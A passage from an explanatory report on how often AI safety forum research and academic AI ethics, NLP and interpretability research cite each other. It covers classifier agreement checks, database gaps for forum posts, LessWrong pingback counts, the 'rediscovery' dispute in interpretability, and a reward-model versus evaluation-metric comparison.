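To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that it had first placed in one of the three rare categories, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as assortativity, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and only 0.38 for integration.

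They then read the model's reasoning wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found it convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of these changes may have corrected human mistakes, but people who have just read an argument for a score no longer judge it independently, so the first pair of figures is a better guide to the model's reliability.

The 95.4% figure is still fairly reliable. Even if the check of 100 disengaged papers had found no mistakes, up to about 3% of all disengaged papers, or about 100, could plausibly belong in other categories. Moving them would lower the figure only to 92.5%, but it could greatly change the three small categories, which have 163 papers in total.

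The 60% and 75% figures are harder to judge because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report no agreement score for the yes-or-no question behind them. The figures also depend on the length of reference lists. If 1.4% of each field's references went to the other field, about 25% of ethics papers with 20 references each and about 40% of safety papers with 36 references each would contain at least one such reference. These match the published shares of papers that refer to the other field, so the gap could arise without any difference in attitude. Counting individual references would show whether safety researchers pay more attention to ethics than ethics researchers pay to safety.

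Among ethics papers that refer to safety, 5.5% (26 papers) fall under radical confrontation, compared with 0.9% (6 papers) of safety papers that refer to ethics. These counts are small, but they show why a rise in citations from one field to another need not mean that relations are improving.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two fields' texts are becoming more similar, mostly because safety papers are getting closer to the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields have also started studying language models, which would bring their vocabulary closer even if neither read the other's papers. Similar text is therefore weak evidence of contact between the fields, as it was in the 2022 map of forum posts and preprints.

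As in Roytburg and Miller's study, the main limitation for this question is that the safety group mixes forum-based and academic research. It includes work from MIRI and Redwood Research alongside papers from university laboratories at Princeton and University College London. If a professor's safety paper cites a MIRI report, the results don't show it because both belong to the safety group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They have released the annotated papers, so someone could relabel the safety authors as forum-based or academic and count the citations between the two groups.

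### Citations that databases miss

Even a study with perfect labels would undercount citations to forum posts. Posts usually have no DOI, so a database can't easily match the same post across different reference lists. Databases are also incomplete for ordinary papers. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research, returned reference data for only 21,633 of the 32,559 conference papers that Muntakim and colleagues looked up.

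Forum users have complained about this for years. Some asked for a button that produces a ready-made reference, like the one on the mathematics site MathOverflow. In the LessWrong note *sayhan yalvacer s shortform*, Yalvacer partly blames the lack of such a button for policy reports neglecting forum research. A button would make posts easier to cite, but it wouldn't make a database count the citations.

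Counting citations to a web page requires the page to show up properly in services such as Google Scholar. The writer gwern got his website indexed by adding a few hidden lines to each page that give its title, author and date, though he still merges duplicate entries by hand. On the EA Forum, one user's search found only about 48 of the site's pages in Google Scholar, some with the wrong title. A developer there was willing to add similar lines to every post, though many authors don't use their real names.

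Authors may also use posts without citing them. In *how to cite lesswrong as an academic source*, a student writing a dissertation asks for help justifying a reference to LessWrong. One commenter suggests treating some posts like papers that haven't been peer reviewed and others like news or textbook chapters, depending on who wrote them. A student with a cautious supervisor might instead cite a paper that makes the same point.

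A citation may credit the wrong author. For example, Roytburg and Miller's reference list gives the author of a 2022 post on two kinds of misalignment as "Alignment Forum". A program that searched for the real author's name would miss this citation.

These gaps affect some parts of the table more than others. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a database records every citation to academic work but only 40% of citations to forum work.

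| | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| Forum authors' citations that go to academic work | 40% | 62.5% |
| Academics' citations that go to forum work | 3% | 1.2% |

Poor coverage of forum posts has produced the whole apparent change in who cites whom. It makes forum authors now seem to cite mainly academic work and academics seem to almost never cite forum authors, as if academia were absorbing forum research.

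### One work at two addresses

Citations can also be split when the same work exists as a web page and as a preprint, as some of the work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site does. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research, cites two works by the same team in different ways. It cites *Towards Monosemanticity* as a blog post and *Toy Models of Superposition* by its arXiv number. A database that covers only arXiv would find the citation to *Toy Models of Superposition* but could easily miss the one to *Towards Monosemanticity*.

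A study that labels works by where they appeared can get trends wrong as well as totals. If 60 academic papers a year cite a forum post, and its author then puts it on arXiv, the next 60 may cite the preprint instead. The study would then report that academics had stopped citing the forum, although they were still citing the same work. It would be better to combine all versions of a work and label it by its author's background.

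Researchers could estimate how many forum citations a database misses by searching the full text of a random sample of academic safety papers for links to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The search would need to include footnotes, since links there may not appear in the reference list. A few hundred papers would be enough for a usable correction to the database's count.

### LessWrong's own link counts

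LessWrong can count links between its own pages, which it calls pingbacks. The site doesn't publish a running total, but a member of its team queried the database in late 2023 and published the results as *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. The table ranks posts by the total karma of the pages that link to them, so a link from a popular post counts for more. Among posts from 2022, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay arguing that AI is likely to kill everyone, came first, with 158 links.

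A commenter joked that their posts would probably all drop off the list if it excluded links between posts by the same author. The list's creator thought these self-links were still informative, because a well-liked follow-up suggests that the original post was good. Self-links may help find good posts that readers have overlooked, which was the list's purpose, but they are useless for measuring contact between communities. A study of that contact should remove them, along with self-citations in papers.

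A post with 158 links from other LessWrong pages might have hundreds of academic citations or none. The link count measures only influence within the forum, so it can fill in just one of the table's four cells, forum to forum. Links from LessWrong to arXiv and journals would help fill in a second. A program could extract these from the text of posts, which would be much easier than finding academic citations of LessWrong posts.

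### Two interpretability communities

Interpretability is a good test case because two communities studied the same systems at the same time, and one of them developed largely on the forums. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both belong to the academic community, describe this history from the academic side.

NLP researchers began publishing focused studies of what language networks learn about grammar around 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular in the field. ACL added a separate interpretability track to its conference in 2020.

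The other community calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 in a series of articles about image recognition, where reverse-engineering a network's internal steps was new. Researchers from that project then moved to Anthropic and switched to language models in 2021. Many newcomers joined from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they feared AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing more widely because it might speed up dangerous AI.

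Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' community, regardless of method, and this approach would suit a wider study of forums and academia. A paper belongs to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment, and to the NLP community if they have close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers.

### The charge of rediscovery

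When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one prominent paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. Others joked on social media that it was time to reinvent probing again. Probing means training a small classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains, and NLP researchers had been doing it since 2016. By 2019 they knew that careless probes can seem to find information in random data.

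The best evidence is a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability that miscredited activation patching, a technique that copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts cause a behaviour. The guide credited it to a 2022 paper known as ROME, but two teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Other guides' reading lists on language models began with papers from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who relied on them would have missed the earlier work.

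A simple count of cross-citations might miss this mistaken credit. Belinkov also co-wrote ROME, so a study could record the citation as a healthy link between the communities. Researchers would have to list the first papers on each method by hand and check whether later papers cite them.

Mechanistic researchers have a reasonable reply, summarised in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), that explaining a network's mechanisms in detail gave deeper insight than earlier methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. They say earlier studies described what single attention heads do (these are components that select which earlier words to use), while Anthropic's work on "induction heads" explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. They also say that mechanistic studies of attention have more often used causal tests to support their results.

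The neglect was mutual. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that the NLP community was mostly unaware of mechanistic research at first. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers may have taken academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many academics didn't know the discussion existed.

So the charge is probably fair for some methods and some papers, but most of the evidence is examples chosen by annoyed people. These examples don't show how common the problem was, or whether researchers from the forums were worse than other newcomers.

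### Workshops since the dispute

NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers have had several chances to meet. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where they discussed the divide. Long-standing NLP researchers have spoken at mechanistic meetings, including a workshop at ICML in 2024 and a regional series in New England. In 2025, BlackboxNLP used a mechanistic interpretability benchmark for a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites an entry by a team of NLP researchers.

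The last example is the strongest because entrants have to use the other community's methods, not just listen to a talk. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops to specialised NLP venues.

Recent surveys also cover both traditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, presents probes and other methods from NLP and says they can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis. But one LessWrong commenter asked why mechanistic researchers still ignored most work on explainable AI and causal discovery, even after running into problems that those fields had already discussed.

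Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the two groups are merging. Many NLP researchers now call their work mechanistic, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they do so partly to attract funding and students. A keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" would therefore make the groups appear to be merging rapidly even if each still cited only its own members.

### Citation counts that come close

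No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count citations between the two interpretability communities. The closest figures come from Muntakim and colleagues, who compared whole fields using papers from NLP conferences, NeurIPS (standing in for machine learning) and computer vision conferences. Their main network links papers partly by text similarity, but they also collected 138,049 actual citations between papers in the corpus. The ratios below are based on those citations and cover 2022 to 2024. A ratio of 1 is what random citation would produce.

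| Citing papers | To NLP | To NeurIPS | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 1.99 | about 0.56 | 0.06 |
| NeurIPS | 0.38 | 2.26 | 0.65 |
| Vision | 0.11 | 1.12 | 2.12 |

The 0.56 follows from the other figures, because each row must average 1 when weighted by the number of papers in each field. NLP and NeurIPS papers each make about 16% of their citations to the other group, but the ratios differ because the corpus has more NLP papers to cite.

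NeurIPS papers therefore cite NLP at little more than a third of the rate expected by chance. Saphra found a similar pattern at ICML 2020, where over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any ACL conference. Most NeurIPS authors did not come from the forums, so any forum-trained researchers who overlooked NLP and rediscovered its results may have been following a habit of machine learning as a whole.

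Within NLP, however, interpretability work clearly had readers beyond the specialists. Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to it come from papers on other subjects. Some of those are probably mislabeled interpretability papers, because a classifier assigned many of the subjects, and in two checks it was right about interpretability in only 78% to 88% of cases.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tests a similar complaint, that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics rarely cite each other. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and alignment researchers did much to develop them. Evaluation metrics score answers to measure how good a system is. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for words that signal each field.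 Fewer than 10% of the cited works came from the other field. The method is rough, since "policy" counts as a sign of reward-model research and "metric" can appear in a paper on almost anything. No benchmark exists for how often two related fields should cite each other.

Gehrmann also tested whether the neglect had consequences. He ran a three-year-old translation metric on the hard part of a recent reward-model benchmark, whose creators had called for more sophisticated methods.

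| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | Old metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

The old metric was far smaller than Aya Expanse, but it nearly matched the best score for translations into German and beat both models for Chinese. It did much worse for translations into English. So the reward-model researchers had missed a useful tool, though it solved only part of their problem.

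The same two steps would work for interpretability. Researchers could take papers on probing from 2021 to 2026, sort them by how their lead authors entered the field, and check how many cite the main NLP papers on probing from before 2021. They would need a comparison group of machine learning researchers with no link to the forums or to NLP. If forum-trained authors cite the older work as often as this group does, the problem is that outsiders in general don't read NLP papers. If they cite it less often, the forums probably made the problem worse. Running the older methods on the newer papers' tasks would then show whether papers that don't cite the older work could have gotten better results by using it.
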